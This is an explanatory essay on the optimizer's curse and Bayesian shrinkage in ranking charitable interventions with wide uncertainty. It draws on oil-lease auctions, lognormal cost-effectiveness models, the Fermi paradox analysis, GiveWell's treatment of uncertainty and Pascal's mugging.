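# The optimizer's curse and Bayesian skepticism in ranking interventions with very wide uncertainty

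## Why the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated. It affects anyone who ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the top one, even when each estimate, taken alone, is neither too high nor too low on average. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and proposed a remedy they called disciplined skepticism, which treats each estimate as evidence and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with prior beliefs about options of that kind.

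The curse matters to philanthropy because some funders compare very different projects by how much good they do per dollar. For projects such as backup food production after a global catastrophe, or research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, the estimates depend on a series of guesses and can span several orders of magnitude. People who make these comparisons disagree about whether to act on the estimates as they stand, discount them, or weigh them against other kinds of reasoning.

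A foundation has thirty proposals and enough money to fund one. Its staff estimate how much good each proposal would do per dollar and fund the one with the highest estimate. Even if they have no favorites and don't tend to be optimistic, over many years the foundation's grants will on average do less good per dollar than the staff estimated.

The true value of a proposal is what it would achieve per dollar. Smith and Winkler think of it as the expected value that analysts would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate error is the gap between the estimate and the true value. It can come from chance, as when a small trial happens to enroll unusually responsive patients, or from a bad assumption or an omitted factor. An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average zero over many repetitions of the study from scratch. The standard deviation measures how widely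 the errors scatter. When errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie within one standard deviation of zero and about 95 percent within two. A noisy estimate has errors with a large standard deviation.

For any given true value, unbiased estimates average out to that value, but a funder needs to know the average true value of proposals with a given estimate, which can be much lower than the estimate. Suppose that 90 of 99 proposals are worth nothing and nine are worth 10 units per dollar, and that each estimate has an error of −10, 0 or +10 with equal chance, so every estimate is unbiased. Typically, 33 proposals would have an estimate of 10. Thirty of these would be worthless proposals with a lucky error and only three would be worth 10, so their average true value would be a little under 1. The proposals with the highest estimates, 20, would all be worth 10. The funder's belief before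 seeing any estimate (here, that one proposal in eleven is worth anything) is called the prior, and the belief that results from combining the prior with the estimate is called the posterior.

### The proof

The argument needs only two facts about the ranking. Call the proposal with the highest estimate W, for winner, and the proposal with the highest true value B, for best. The staff know which one is W. They do not know which one is B, and the two may or may not be the same. Since W has the highest estimate, est(W) is at least as large as est(B). Since B has the highest true value, true(B) is at least as large as true(W). It follows that

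est(W) − true(W) ≥ est(B) − true(W) ≥ est(B) − true(B).

The left-hand side is the disappointment, the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its true value. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of B. Which proposal is B depends only on the true values, so selection does not affect that error, and it averages zero. The average disappointment is therefore zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post with the same derivation, adds that the average is zero only if the ranking is certain to pick the best option, and positive otherwise.

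This can happen even if no individual estimate is faulty. A proposal can reach the top of the list because it is good or because its error is favorable, and usually both have helped, so choosing the highest estimate partly selects for positive error. The same blog post describes a case in which the staff make two independent estimates of every proposal, choose the winner with one set, and use the other to estimate its value. The second estimate is unbiased because its error had no influence on the choice. Data scientists hold back part of their data for this reason when they pick the best of several models. The drawback is that evidence reserved for judging the winner cannot help to choose it.

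### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of equal standard deviation. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) starts its derivation from the fact that the highest of several estimates is below a given level only if all of them are. All three estimates fall below zero one time in eight, so the highest estimate is too high the other seven times. On average it is 0.85 standard deviations above zero, which is also the expected disappointment. If the errors have a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, a funder who picks the highest-rated of three programs that save no lives will expect, on average, to save 85 lives per million dollars.

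The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations of the estimation error for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about two standard deviations, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser 2011). So a foundation that goes from considering ten proposals to thirty adds about half a standard deviation to its expected disappointment. Doubling the noise in its estimates would double the expected disappointment. These figures assume independent errors; errors shared across options weaken the effect.

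Options of equal worth are an extreme case, since even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler therefore also simulated three options whose true values lie an equal distance apart, with the same errors of one standard deviation. The disappointment figures they first published for this case were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed the mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007) traced it to their simulation model and issued new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction. The corrected results include the following.

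| Distance between neighboring true values (standard deviations of error) | Expected disappointment (standard deviations) | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse weakens as the options differ more in value, because a clearly superior option can rank first without a favorable error. But it weakens much more slowly than the original paper indicated. At a difference of one standard deviation, the paper reported a disappointment of 0.22, but the correct figure is 0.54.

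The difference between those two numbers is the average value lost by not always picking the best option. Disappointment includes this loss as well as any amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the best option's true value. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best one 73 percent of the time, the middle one about 22 percent and the worst one about 5 percent, for an average loss of 0.32. Adding this to 0.22 gives 0.54. The other rows of the correction fit the same pattern, so the original simulation apparently compared the winning estimate with the best option's true value instead of the chosen option's. Smith and Winkler do not discuss the cause, but given the arithmetic, another explanation seems unlikely.

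### Oil leases, capital budgets and decision trees

Bidders encountered this problem before people who rank options did. In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, published an article on sealed bids for drilling rights. Companies had found plenty of oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico, but the engineers wrote that their leases there had paid "something less than the local credit union" since 1950 (quoted in Thaler (1988), *The Winner's Curse*). Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, recount the explanation that the auctions a company won were not a random sample of its bids, but the ones in which its geologists had been especially hopeful.

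The engineers' data show how widely expert judgments of the same tract could differ. Among serious competitors, the highest bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest. At the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On 26 percent of the tracts, the winner bid at least four times as much as the runner-up. Four years after the engineers' article, *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) modeled their hypothesis formally and found that it held well beyond the oil business.

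Thaler reports two studies that reached different conclusions about whether the companies lost money on the Gulf leases. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found an average loss of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969, and 62 percent of the tracts were dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, using a lower discount rate and other assumptions about prices, found that the firms made money overall. Even a profitable firm can earn less than it expected, though, and 12 of the 18 bidders they examined would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. The median firm should have bid about two thirds of what it did.

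In auctions, this effect is called the winner's curse. Many bidders estimate the value of one object, which is worth the same to all of them, and the most optimistic bidder tends to win. In the optimizer's curse, one decision maker estimates the value of many objects, and the most overestimated one tends to get the money. Both select for overestimates, but an auction also involves rivals and a price. Having more rivals is a reason to bid higher, in order to win, but also a reason to bid lower, because beating fifty bidders suggests a larger overestimate than beating two. In the usual kind of sealed-bid sale, the winner pays what it bid, so overestimating the object's value raises the price it pays and can leave it worse off than if it had not bid. Thaler distinguishes this loss from a milder version, closer to the funder's problem, in which the winner makes a profit but a smaller one than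 it expected.

An experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson, also in Thaler's survey, shows how strong this selection can be. In 48 sealed-bid auctions, they sold business students jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Although the students underestimated the value on average, the winners overpaid by about $2 on average because each jar went to the highest bidder rather than a typical one.

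The step from auctions to ordinary choices came in corporate finance, with K. C. Brown's 1974 note in the *Journal of Finance* on the apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects. Firms adopt projects with high estimates and drop those with low ones, so the estimates for adopted projects look too high afterwards even if the estimates for the whole batch were unbiased. A minimum score for approval is enough to produce this effect, without competing bidders or a single winner. Harrison and March, writing in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 1984, studied the difference between a decision's outcome and its estimate, which they called postdecision surprise. Smith and Winkler cite both articles as well as the oil engineers.

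The statistician Andrew Gelman independently reached much the same result in a paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, published in 2007, a year after Smith and Winkler's. He discusses it in a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman 2026). Smith and Winkler deal with one choice among many options whose estimates differ in reliability, while Gelman and his colleagues dealt with many separate choices between two options, one for each subgroup of cases, and asked what the whole set of decisions was worth. If the analyst takes the better-looking option in every subgroup and averages the winning estimates, the average comes out too high.

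### An inflated figure and a wrong choice

Gelman stresses that in his setting the fault lies in the forecast of what the optimizer's decisions will yield, not in the decisions themselves. For a funder, this is the less harmful half of the problem. If all thirty estimates are equally noisy, with bell-curve errors, and the staff know nothing else that sets the proposals apart, the proposal with the highest estimate is still the best bet. It will often not be the best proposal, as the 73 percent in the corrected table shows, but no other way of choosing from the same thirty numbers would do better on average. In this case, correcting for the curse lowers all the high estimates without changing the ranking.

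The inflated estimate can still distort decisions other than the ranking. A foundation may use it to decide whether the top-ranked intervention meets a minimum standard, how large next year's budget should be, or whether to spend now or save. Each decision compares that intervention with something that did not go through the same selection, so the comparison unfairly favors the intervention.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking itself can be wrong. A comment under Muehlhauser's post gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of the number inside. One label reads 50 and is exact. For each of the other nine, someone rolled two twenty-sided dice, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to the true count. Those nine labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A chooser who goes by the labels takes the box marked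 60. But each of the nine noisy boxes holds 45 coins, so the chooser gets five fewer coins than the exact box holds. If the dice were rolled again, at least one of the nine labels would exceed 50 about 94 percent of the time.

The chooser could have suspected this without opening a box. The nine noisy labels average 48.6, below 50, and vary about as much as the dice alone would cause, so they give very little evidence that any of the nine boxes is fuller than the rest. A prior formalizes this reasoning. Ranking by posterior averages moves each estimate toward the prior, and moves noisier estimates further, so a precise estimate of 50 can rank above a noisy estimate of 60. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that, with the right prior, this method removes the average disappointment and yields at least as much true value as ranking by the raw estimates. Neither guarantee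 holds if the prior is wrong.

If two proposals are equally good and their errors are symmetrical, each will rank first half the time, even if one's errors are four times as wide, because the difference between the two estimates is equally likely to go either way. But among ten equally good proposals, five with the narrower errors and five with the wider ones, one of the noisier five will rank first about nine times in ten. A list that mixes a few well-studied programs with many speculative ones will therefore tend to have a speculative one at the top, whether or not the speculative ones are any better. This tendency is stronger when the speculative estimates are products of many uncertain factors.

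## How multiplied uncertainties spread an estimate over orders of magnitude

Nobody has measured how well backup food production works in a nuclear winter, because there has never been one. Analysts who want a figure for a rare catastrophe usually split the problem into parts, estimate each part and multiply. A typical calculation is

value per dollar = (yearly probability × years of protection × share of value lost × share of the loss prevented) ÷ cost.

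Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year and would destroy 10 percent of the value of humanity's future. A $100 million program would prevent a fifth of that loss if the catastrophe came within the next 20 years. The chance of that is about 10 percent, so the program preserves 10% × 10% × 20% = 0.2 percent of the future's value, or 0.002 percent per million dollars. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares backup foods with AI safety research in this way, with a few more factors.

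The factors multiply because each one limits what the others can achieve. A program that would prevent the entire loss is worth nothing if the catastrophe never comes. Multiplying also carries errors through to the result, so an analyst who overestimates the yearly probability threefold overestimates the value per dollar threefold. Some of these factors are very uncertain. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which "skeptics" put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.001 and a "concerned" group put it at 0.25, a 250-fold difference in one factor.

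### Why the spread grows more slowly than it seems

A calculation might have six factors: the five above and the chance that governments would use the program's plans. For each factor, the analyst gives a 90 percent interval, with a 5 percent chance that the true value is below it and a 5 percent chance that it is above. The top of each interval is ten times the bottom, for example 0.1 to 1 percent a year.

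Combining the six lowest values, and then the six highest, gives a range that spans a factor of a million, which is far too wide. Usually some factors are better than expected and others worse, so the errors partly cancel. If the factors are independent, the chance that all six lie beyond the favorable ends of their ranges is one in 64 million.

We can use logarithms to calculate how much the factors' errors cancel. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and dividing by the cost means subtracting its logarithm. When we add or subtract independent quantities, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. With six equally uncertain factors, the logarithm of the product therefore has six times the variance of one factor's logarithm, and √6, or about 2.45, times the standard deviation. Each factor's interval covers one order of magnitude,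 so the product's interval covers about 2.45, a factor of about 280.

This calculation is exact if each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. It is often a fair approximation even if the factors have other distributions, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities tends toward a bell curve as long as no single one dominates, so the product tends toward a lognormal distribution.

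The spread of a lognormal distribution depends on one number, σ, the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. A 90 percent interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so

σ = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29.

For a single factor that spans ten, σ is 0.70. For the product of six such factors it is 0.70 × 2.45 = 1.71.

### Why the mean can be hundreds of times the median

The median of a lognormal distribution is the value that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The truth is also as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. But these two errors have very different effects on the average. If the median is 1, the average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05. The wider the distribution, the further the mean rises above the median:

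mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The following table applies this formula to products of six independent lognormal factors.

| 90% interval of each factor spans | σ of the product | 90% interval of the product spans | Mean ÷ median | Chance that the truth is below the mean | Share of the mean that comes from the top 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 15 | 1.4 | 66% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.71 | 280 | 4.3 | 80% | 53% |
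| 100 | 3.43 | 80,000 | 360 | 96% | 96% |

When each factor spans a hundredfold range, the mean of the product is about 360 times the median, which is above the top of the 90 percent interval, at about 280 times the median. An analyst who uses the mean is relying almost entirely on the most favorable 5 percent of cases, and the program will do worse than the mean 96 percent of the time.

The spread also magnifies the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten programs are equally good, and the analyst estimates each one by multiplying six best guesses whose errors are as large as the intervals imply. The highest of the ten estimates is still 1.54 standard deviations too high on average, but now on a logarithmic scale. If the top of each interval is ten times the bottom, the winner's estimate is typically about 14 times its true value, and if the top is 100 times the bottom, about 200 times. An error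 that all ten estimates share, such as too high a probability of nuclear war, does not change the ranking.

### What multiplying best guesses leaves out

Many calculations use one best guess per factor, with no intervals. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this habit created a famous puzzle in astronomy. Our galaxy has so many stars that many people expect it to contain other civilizations, yet nobody has seen a sign of one. The expectation comes from calculations like the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the number of years a civilization remains detectable.

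In its simplest example, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a given star has a civilization. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product of the best guesses is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that would mean 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of finding none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

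Sandberg and colleagues then drew each factor at random from its range many times and found that the galaxy was empty in 21 percent of cases. A few low factors are enough to make the product tiny, and high values elsewhere cannot make up for them because no factor can be more than twice its best guess. Multiplying the best guesses gives the correct mean of 100 civilizations, but the median is only about 9, and the mean alone doesn't show how often the number is close to zero.

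They repeated the exercise with real estimates of the Drake equation's factors. When they drew each factor from the values that other researchers had published, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, with a 30 percent chance of being below one. When they used their own assessment of the scientific uncertainty, the mean was 27 million and the median 0.32, with a 52 percent chance of being below one.

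The second result depends heavily on one factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. For the underlying rate they used a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, a judgment other scientists could dispute. Even with all the other factors fixed at the most optimistic published values, uncertainty about this one left a 41 percent chance of a number below one. On a logarithmic scale, the resulting distribution looks like two overlapping bell curves rather than the single curve of a lognormal, because life either starts on a good share of planets or almost never starts, and seven factors are too few to smooth this out.

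The mean does little to tell us whether we are alone, because that depends on how likely very low values are. A funder who asks how much good a program does on average needs the mean, and can get it by multiplying best guesses if the factors are independent and each guess is a mean. But people often use the geometric mean of a low and a high estimate (the square root of their product), as Vasco Grilo points out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *making better estimates with scarce information*. For a lognormal factor, this is the median. Multiplying six medians gives the median of the product, which in the last row of the table is 360 times lower than the mean.

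Dividing by an average cost causes a further error, because the average of 1/cost is higher than 1 divided by the average cost. According to *Making better estimates with scarce information*, dividing by the mean of a lognormal quantity gives a result 4 percent too low if its 90 percent interval spans a factor of two, and 39 percent too low if it spans a factor of ten. The post also estimates the number of planets in the galaxy that could support intelligent life by dividing the number of stars by the number of stars per suitable planet. With intervals spanning two to three orders of magnitude, the mean is 3.5 billion planets, while dividing one best guess by the other gives 100 million.

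Averaging the cost per life instead of the lives saved per dollar can mislead in a similar way. Another forum post, *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, describes a $1,000 program with a 4.8 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 95.2 percent chance of saving one. The average cost per life across the two outcomes is $952, but the program saves 49 lives on average, or one for every $20.

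### Ranking by mean, median or the chance of being better

A funder's choice of summary statistic can decide how programs rank when their distributions are wide, but it rarely matters when they are narrow. In the following example, options A and B have independent lognormal distributions, and B's 90 percent interval spans a factor of 1,000.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 0.3 |
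| σ | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 90% interval | 0.44 to 2.3 | 0.0095 to 9.5 |
| Mean | 1.13 | 2.72 |
| Chance of being the better option | 71% | 29% |

B's mean is 2.4 times A's, but A has the higher median and is the better option 71 percent of the time. About two thirds of B's mean comes from its top 5 percent of cases. Without those cases, B's mean would be 0.93, below A's. So a funder who prefers B has to trust the part of the distribution that the analyst probably knows least about.

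This is a reason to compare options by the chance that one is better. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that this chance is probably more robust than the ratio of the means, which is sensitive to the variance. However, it ignores how much better the winner is. A program certain to save two lives is better than the program that might save 1,000 lives 95.2 percent of the time, but a funder who always chose the certain program would save two lives per grant instead of an average of 49. A 90 percent interval would not reveal the problem, because the uncertain program's 5th and 95th percentiles are both one life.

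Of two independent lognormal options, the one with the higher median is always more likely to be better. This can fail for other distributions. Suppose option X is worth 10 with a probability of 51 percent and otherwise nothing, while option Y is worth 9 with a probability of 51 percent and otherwise 11. X has the higher median, 10 against 9, but Y is better 74 percent of the time.

The chance that an option is the best also depends on how many options there are. Suppose a funder compares A with ten independent options that all have B's distribution. A still has the highest median and a 71 percent chance of beating any given one of the ten. But A has only about a 5 percent chance of being the best of all eleven, compared with 9 or 10 percent for each of the others, because at least one of the ten will probably do very well. With more than two options, "the chance of being better" can therefore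 mean the chance of beating one particular alternative or the chance of beating all of them, and the two can favor different programs.

### When the lognormal model misleads

The figure of 280 is for six independent factors. If the logarithms of every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.3, the product's interval would span a factor of about 7,500 and its mean would be 39 times its median. Positive correlation would arise if an analyst who is optimistic about one factor tends to be optimistic about the rest. With a correlation of −0.1, the interval would span a factor of only 54 and the mean would be about twice the median. Negative correlation is also plausible, because a worse war destroys more of value but leaves fewer factories and roads to produce and distribute backup food. Multiplying the endpoints gives a factor of a million, which is correct only if all the factors rise and fall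 together perfectly.

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen et al., 2004) warns risk analysts against assuming independence merely because it is convenient. The resulting distribution may be about right in the middle, but its spread can be too wide or too narrow, and the probabilities of extreme values can be badly wrong. This is a serious problem for cost-effectiveness estimates, because the mean of a wide lognormal depends on extreme values.

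Factors with zero correlation can still depend on each other in ways that change the result. Ferson and colleagues added two quantities that were each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25, and linked them in ten ways that all had a correlation of about zero. The chance that the sum was below 14 ranged from zero to almost 30 percent. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so hidden links between factors can change a product's tails in the same way.

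Even with one factor and no correlations, the mean depends on how the analyst interprets the ends of the interval. Suppose an expert says that a program's value lies between 0.01 and 10. The median is 0.32 in every case, but the mean is 1.5 if the expert meant a 95 percent interval, 2.9 for a 90 percent interval, and 12 for an 80 percent interval. Few people who give a rough range could say which they meant. Raising the upper end of the 90 percent interval from 10 to 100 has an even larger effect, increasing the mean from 2.9 to 50.

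*making better estimates with scarce information* treats this sensitivity as a source of personal bias. Grilo replies that a high mean is a strength of the method as long as the upper tail is realistic. Where it isn't, he suggests truncating the distribution or capping its values, and he recommends trying the narrowest and widest reasonable intervals to see how much the mean changes. These checks are sensible, but someone still has to choose the cap, and few programs against rare catastrophes have a record that could guide the choice. A lognormal could also understate the mean if the true distribution follows a power law, which has a heavier upper tail.

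A lognormal quantity is always positive, so the model leaves out the realistic possibilities that an untried program achieves nothing or does harm. If option B had a 60 percent chance of having no effect and otherwise kept its old distribution, its mean would fall from 2.72 to 1.09, slightly below A's, and its median would be zero. A 30 percent chance that B does as much harm as it was supposed to do good would lower the mean by the same amount. An analyst can add these possibilities as separate cases, but widening the lognormal interval to allow for them raises the mean instead of lowering it.

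A lognormal distribution is a poor fit for some probabilities and shares because it allows values above 100 percent. If its 90 percent interval runs from 3 to 90 percent, it puts a 4 percent chance on such values. For these factors, analysts often use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1.

Lohn objects to describing ignorance by a probability. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at one third, the share among the sides you have seen. But the die could have as few as one star or as many as four, so the probability could be anywhere from one sixth to two thirds. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the upper one Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. An expert who gives a 25 percent probability of an AI catastrophe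 might have solid evidence for that figure, so that Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. Another expert who gives the same probability might know almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997.

A single probability does not show this difference, and neither does any product calculated from it. Separating the two figures shows the ignorance, but it does not give a funder a way to rank programs. For the second expert, the value per dollar of preventing the catastrophe could lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 1,000, and the two figures do not indicate where in that range the mean should be.

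## The case for funding whatever has the highest expected value

The expected value of a program is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. People who would fund whatever has the highest expected value can accept everything said so far about disappointment, because a funder's aim is to do good, not to forecast its results correctly. If the best available program achieves half its estimated value, funding it still does more good than funding a mediocre program and predicting the result exactly.

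### Corrections that leave the order alone

Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for moving an estimate toward the prior. When every option has the same prior and equally noisy estimates, shrinkage usually doesn't change their ranking. Suppose programs of one kind are worth 10 units per dollar on average, and each estimate gets a quarter of the weight while that average gets the rest. Estimates of 60, 40 and 20 become 22.5, 17.5 and 12.5. The same program still comes first, so a funder with one grant to make would choose it with or without shrinkage.

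Even with equal noise, the argument assumes that gross blunders are rare. If errors follow a bell curve, a higher estimate never implies a lower average true value. But suppose one spreadsheet in fifty contains a mistake that makes its answer meaningless. In a field where no known program is worth more than 50, an estimate of 10,000 is almost certainly the result of such a mistake. It therefore provides almost no information about the program, whose posterior average returns to the prior average of about 10. A program with a believable estimate of 40 would have a higher posterior average.

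Unequal noise is the more common problem. Suppose the programs' true values have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. A careful study of program A has a standard error of 5, and a rough model of program B has a standard error of 20. Bayes' rule then gives A's estimate a weight of 80 percent and B's a weight of 20 percent, with the rest going to the average of 10 in each case. If the estimates are 20 for A and 45 for B, the posterior averages are 18 and 17. B has the lower expected value even though its raw estimate is more than twice A's, and it would need an estimate above 50 to overtake A.

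The result extends beyond bell curves. Vaeth (2025) proves that less precise signals leave the posterior average closer to the prior for any symmetric, log-concave prior (roughly, one with a single peak and no heavy tails), if errors are symmetric and larger errors are less likely. The argument that correcting the estimates leaves their order unchanged is therefore reasonable for a list of equally speculative programs, but not for a list that mixes them with programs backed by large trials.

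### Why a complete expectation carries no curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy, choosing the intervention with the highest posterior mean, also maximizes expected value. A defender of expected value can say that the raw estimates were never expected values, and that the rule works as long as people apply it to estimates that account for all their doubts.

The reason is that, by a rule of probability, the average of one's possible future expectations equals one's present expectation. The earlier example of 99 proposals, nine worth 10 units and the rest nothing, illustrates this. With errors of −10, 0 or +10, the typical results are as follows.

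| Estimate | Number of proposals | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 30 | 0 |
| 0 | 33 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 33 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 3 | 10 |

Before seeing an estimate, the funder expects a proposal to be worth 90 ÷ 99, or 0.91. Afterwards it will expect 0, 0.91 or 10, and the average of these, weighted by how often each occurs, is also 0.91. If the average were lower, the funder would know in advance that the evidence would lower its expectation on average, and should lower that expectation right away.

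The same reasoning applies to choosing a winner. Given any set of estimates, the funder calculates each proposal's expected value and picks the proposal with the highest. The estimates already determine which proposal wins, so knowing which one won adds no information. The winner's true value may be above or below its expected value, but the difference averages zero for every possible set of estimates, and therefore overall.

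The statistician Dawid argued in 1994 that a posterior does not depend on whether the analyst picked the quantity beforehand or because of its result, since the posterior already takes account of all the data. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated this with simulated drug tests. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew ten true effects with a standard deviation of 1 and added errors with a standard deviation of 2. He recorded a random drug in half of the runs and the drug with the best result in the other half. The winners had higher results, but among drugs with the same result, the winners' true effects were on average no lower than those of drugs picked at random. In both groups, each extra point in the result was associated with about a fifth of a point in the true effect.

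This simulation assumes that the analyst knows how good such drugs are on average and that their effects are independent. Senn also considered drugs from a single chemical class when the average effect of the class is unknown. In his example, one drug has a result of 3 and the others average 1. If the effects are independent, the best estimate for the top drug is 2, however many others there are. If all the drugs in the class are equally good, Senn's formula gives an estimate of 1.6 with two drugs, 1.27 with five and 1.01 with a hundred. Under intermediate assumptions, the other results can raise the estimate above 2. It is about 2.2 with a hundred drugs when the class accounts for a quarter of the variation in effects.

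A complete posterior is still not subject to the curse here, because it takes all the results into account. But an analyst who evaluates each program only on its own evidence has not calculated one. If nine backup food programs look poor, that is usually a reason to expect less of the tenth. Statisticians also disagree about how to describe the problem. According to *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation of an adaptive design* (2025), Harville argued in 2022 for a posterior that accounts for the act of selection, and showed that this can amount to using a different prior.

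### Counting the same doubt twice

If an estimate already includes the analyst's doubts, discounting it again for uncertainty counts them twice. The charity evaluator GiveWell made this objection in December 2023, in reply to a critic, Noah Haber. Haber had proposed that GiveWell put a probability distribution on each input of its models, simulate the results, and rank programs by a low percentile, such as the 20th, instead of the best guess. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* argues that most of the inputs are already posterior beliefs, so Haber's method would mean "over-correcting our best guess."

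One trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their income as adults by 10 percent. No other study has replicated the finding, and it seems too large given the small effects on schooling, so GiveWell counts only 13 percent of it, an increase of 1.3 percent. GiveWell makes little or no adjustment for seasonal malaria medicine because several good trials had similar results. Ranking interventions by the 20th percentile of their estimated value would penalize deworming again for the same weak evidence.

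Double counting can change which program gets the money. Suppose the rough model's estimate for program B had been 60 instead of 45. B's posterior average would be 20, above A's 18, and B would be the better choice. A funder who mistook these averages for raw estimates and shrank them again would get 12 for B and 16.4 for A, and would wrongly fund A.

GiveWell prefers to adjust the inputs because its staff have a better sense of a plausible effect on income than of a plausible cost-effectiveness for a whole program. This is mathematically valid if the inputs are independent, because multiplying their posterior averages then gives the posterior average of the whole. However, adjusting the inputs doesn't correct for a factor that the model leaves out. GiveWell acknowledges this limitation and also considers expert opinion and an organization's track record when it makes grants.

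The objection holds only if analysts have included their doubts, and GiveWell found cases where it had not. To estimate how far insecticide resistance weakens bed nets, it took raw averages of tests that expose mosquitoes to insecticide, although in many countries the share killed ranged from 0 to 100 percent. These averages reduced the nets' estimated effect by 59 percent in Chad but only 14 percent in neighboring Nigeria. Another calculation implied that rotavirus caused 2 percent of young children's deaths from diarrhea in Bihar, India, and 36 percent in Bauchi, Nigeria. GiveWell considered the gap implausible, partly because a trial in India had found that a rotavirus vaccine reduced severe gastroenteritis by 54 percent.

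GiveWell has a research staff and trial data for many of the programs it evaluates. An analyst who builds a quick model of a rare catastrophe has neither, and may enter the first plausible number for each factor. Discounting the result may be the first time anyone has adjusted for the uncertainty. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, had this kind of estimate in mind when he argued in 2011 against taking expected-value estimates literally. Even careful adjustments are hard to check. GiveWell says it doesn't know whether its 87 percent cut to the deworming result is too large or too small, because nobody observes the true effect.

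### What caution can cost

If some programs are a thousand times better than others, a funder who insists on good measurements may miss nearly all the good it could do. Suppose a funder rates twenty speculative programs, and both the true values and the errors in its estimates are lognormal. The 90 percent interval spans a factor of 1,000 for the true values and a factor of ten for the errors. The top-rated program will typically have an estimate about 60 times the median and a true value about 40 times the median. A funder who instead chooses a well-measured program worth three times the median gives up more than nine tenths of that true value.

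If the two spreads are swapped, so that the true values span a factor of ten and the errors a factor of 1,000, the estimates are spread just as widely as before, and the top one is again about 60 times the median. But the program behind it is typically worth only 1.5 times the median, and the cautious funder does about twice as well. The funder can't tell the two cases apart from the estimates alone and needs separate evidence on how much programs really differ.

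This is an argument against a fixed penalty for uncertainty, not against shrinkage. A funder with the right prior would barely shrink the estimates in the first case and choose the speculative program.

### Very small probabilities

Differences in estimated value are greatest when a program might prevent human extinction, because even a tiny reduction in the risk, multiplied by the value of the whole future, can exceed any ordinary benefit. Critics compare this reasoning to a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems worth more than the wallet. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger exploits a descendant of Pascal by citing research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

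One way to resist the mugger is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that any threshold "seems arbitrary, regardless of where it is set." It also points out that a 1 in 100 risk of extinction per century is the same as a 1 in 5.2 billion risk per minute, so with a threshold between the two, whether the risk counts would depend on how someone describes it. This is a good objection to a threshold for each separate event, but a weaker one to a threshold for the total difference a grant makes to the risk, because that total stays the same however one divides up the century.

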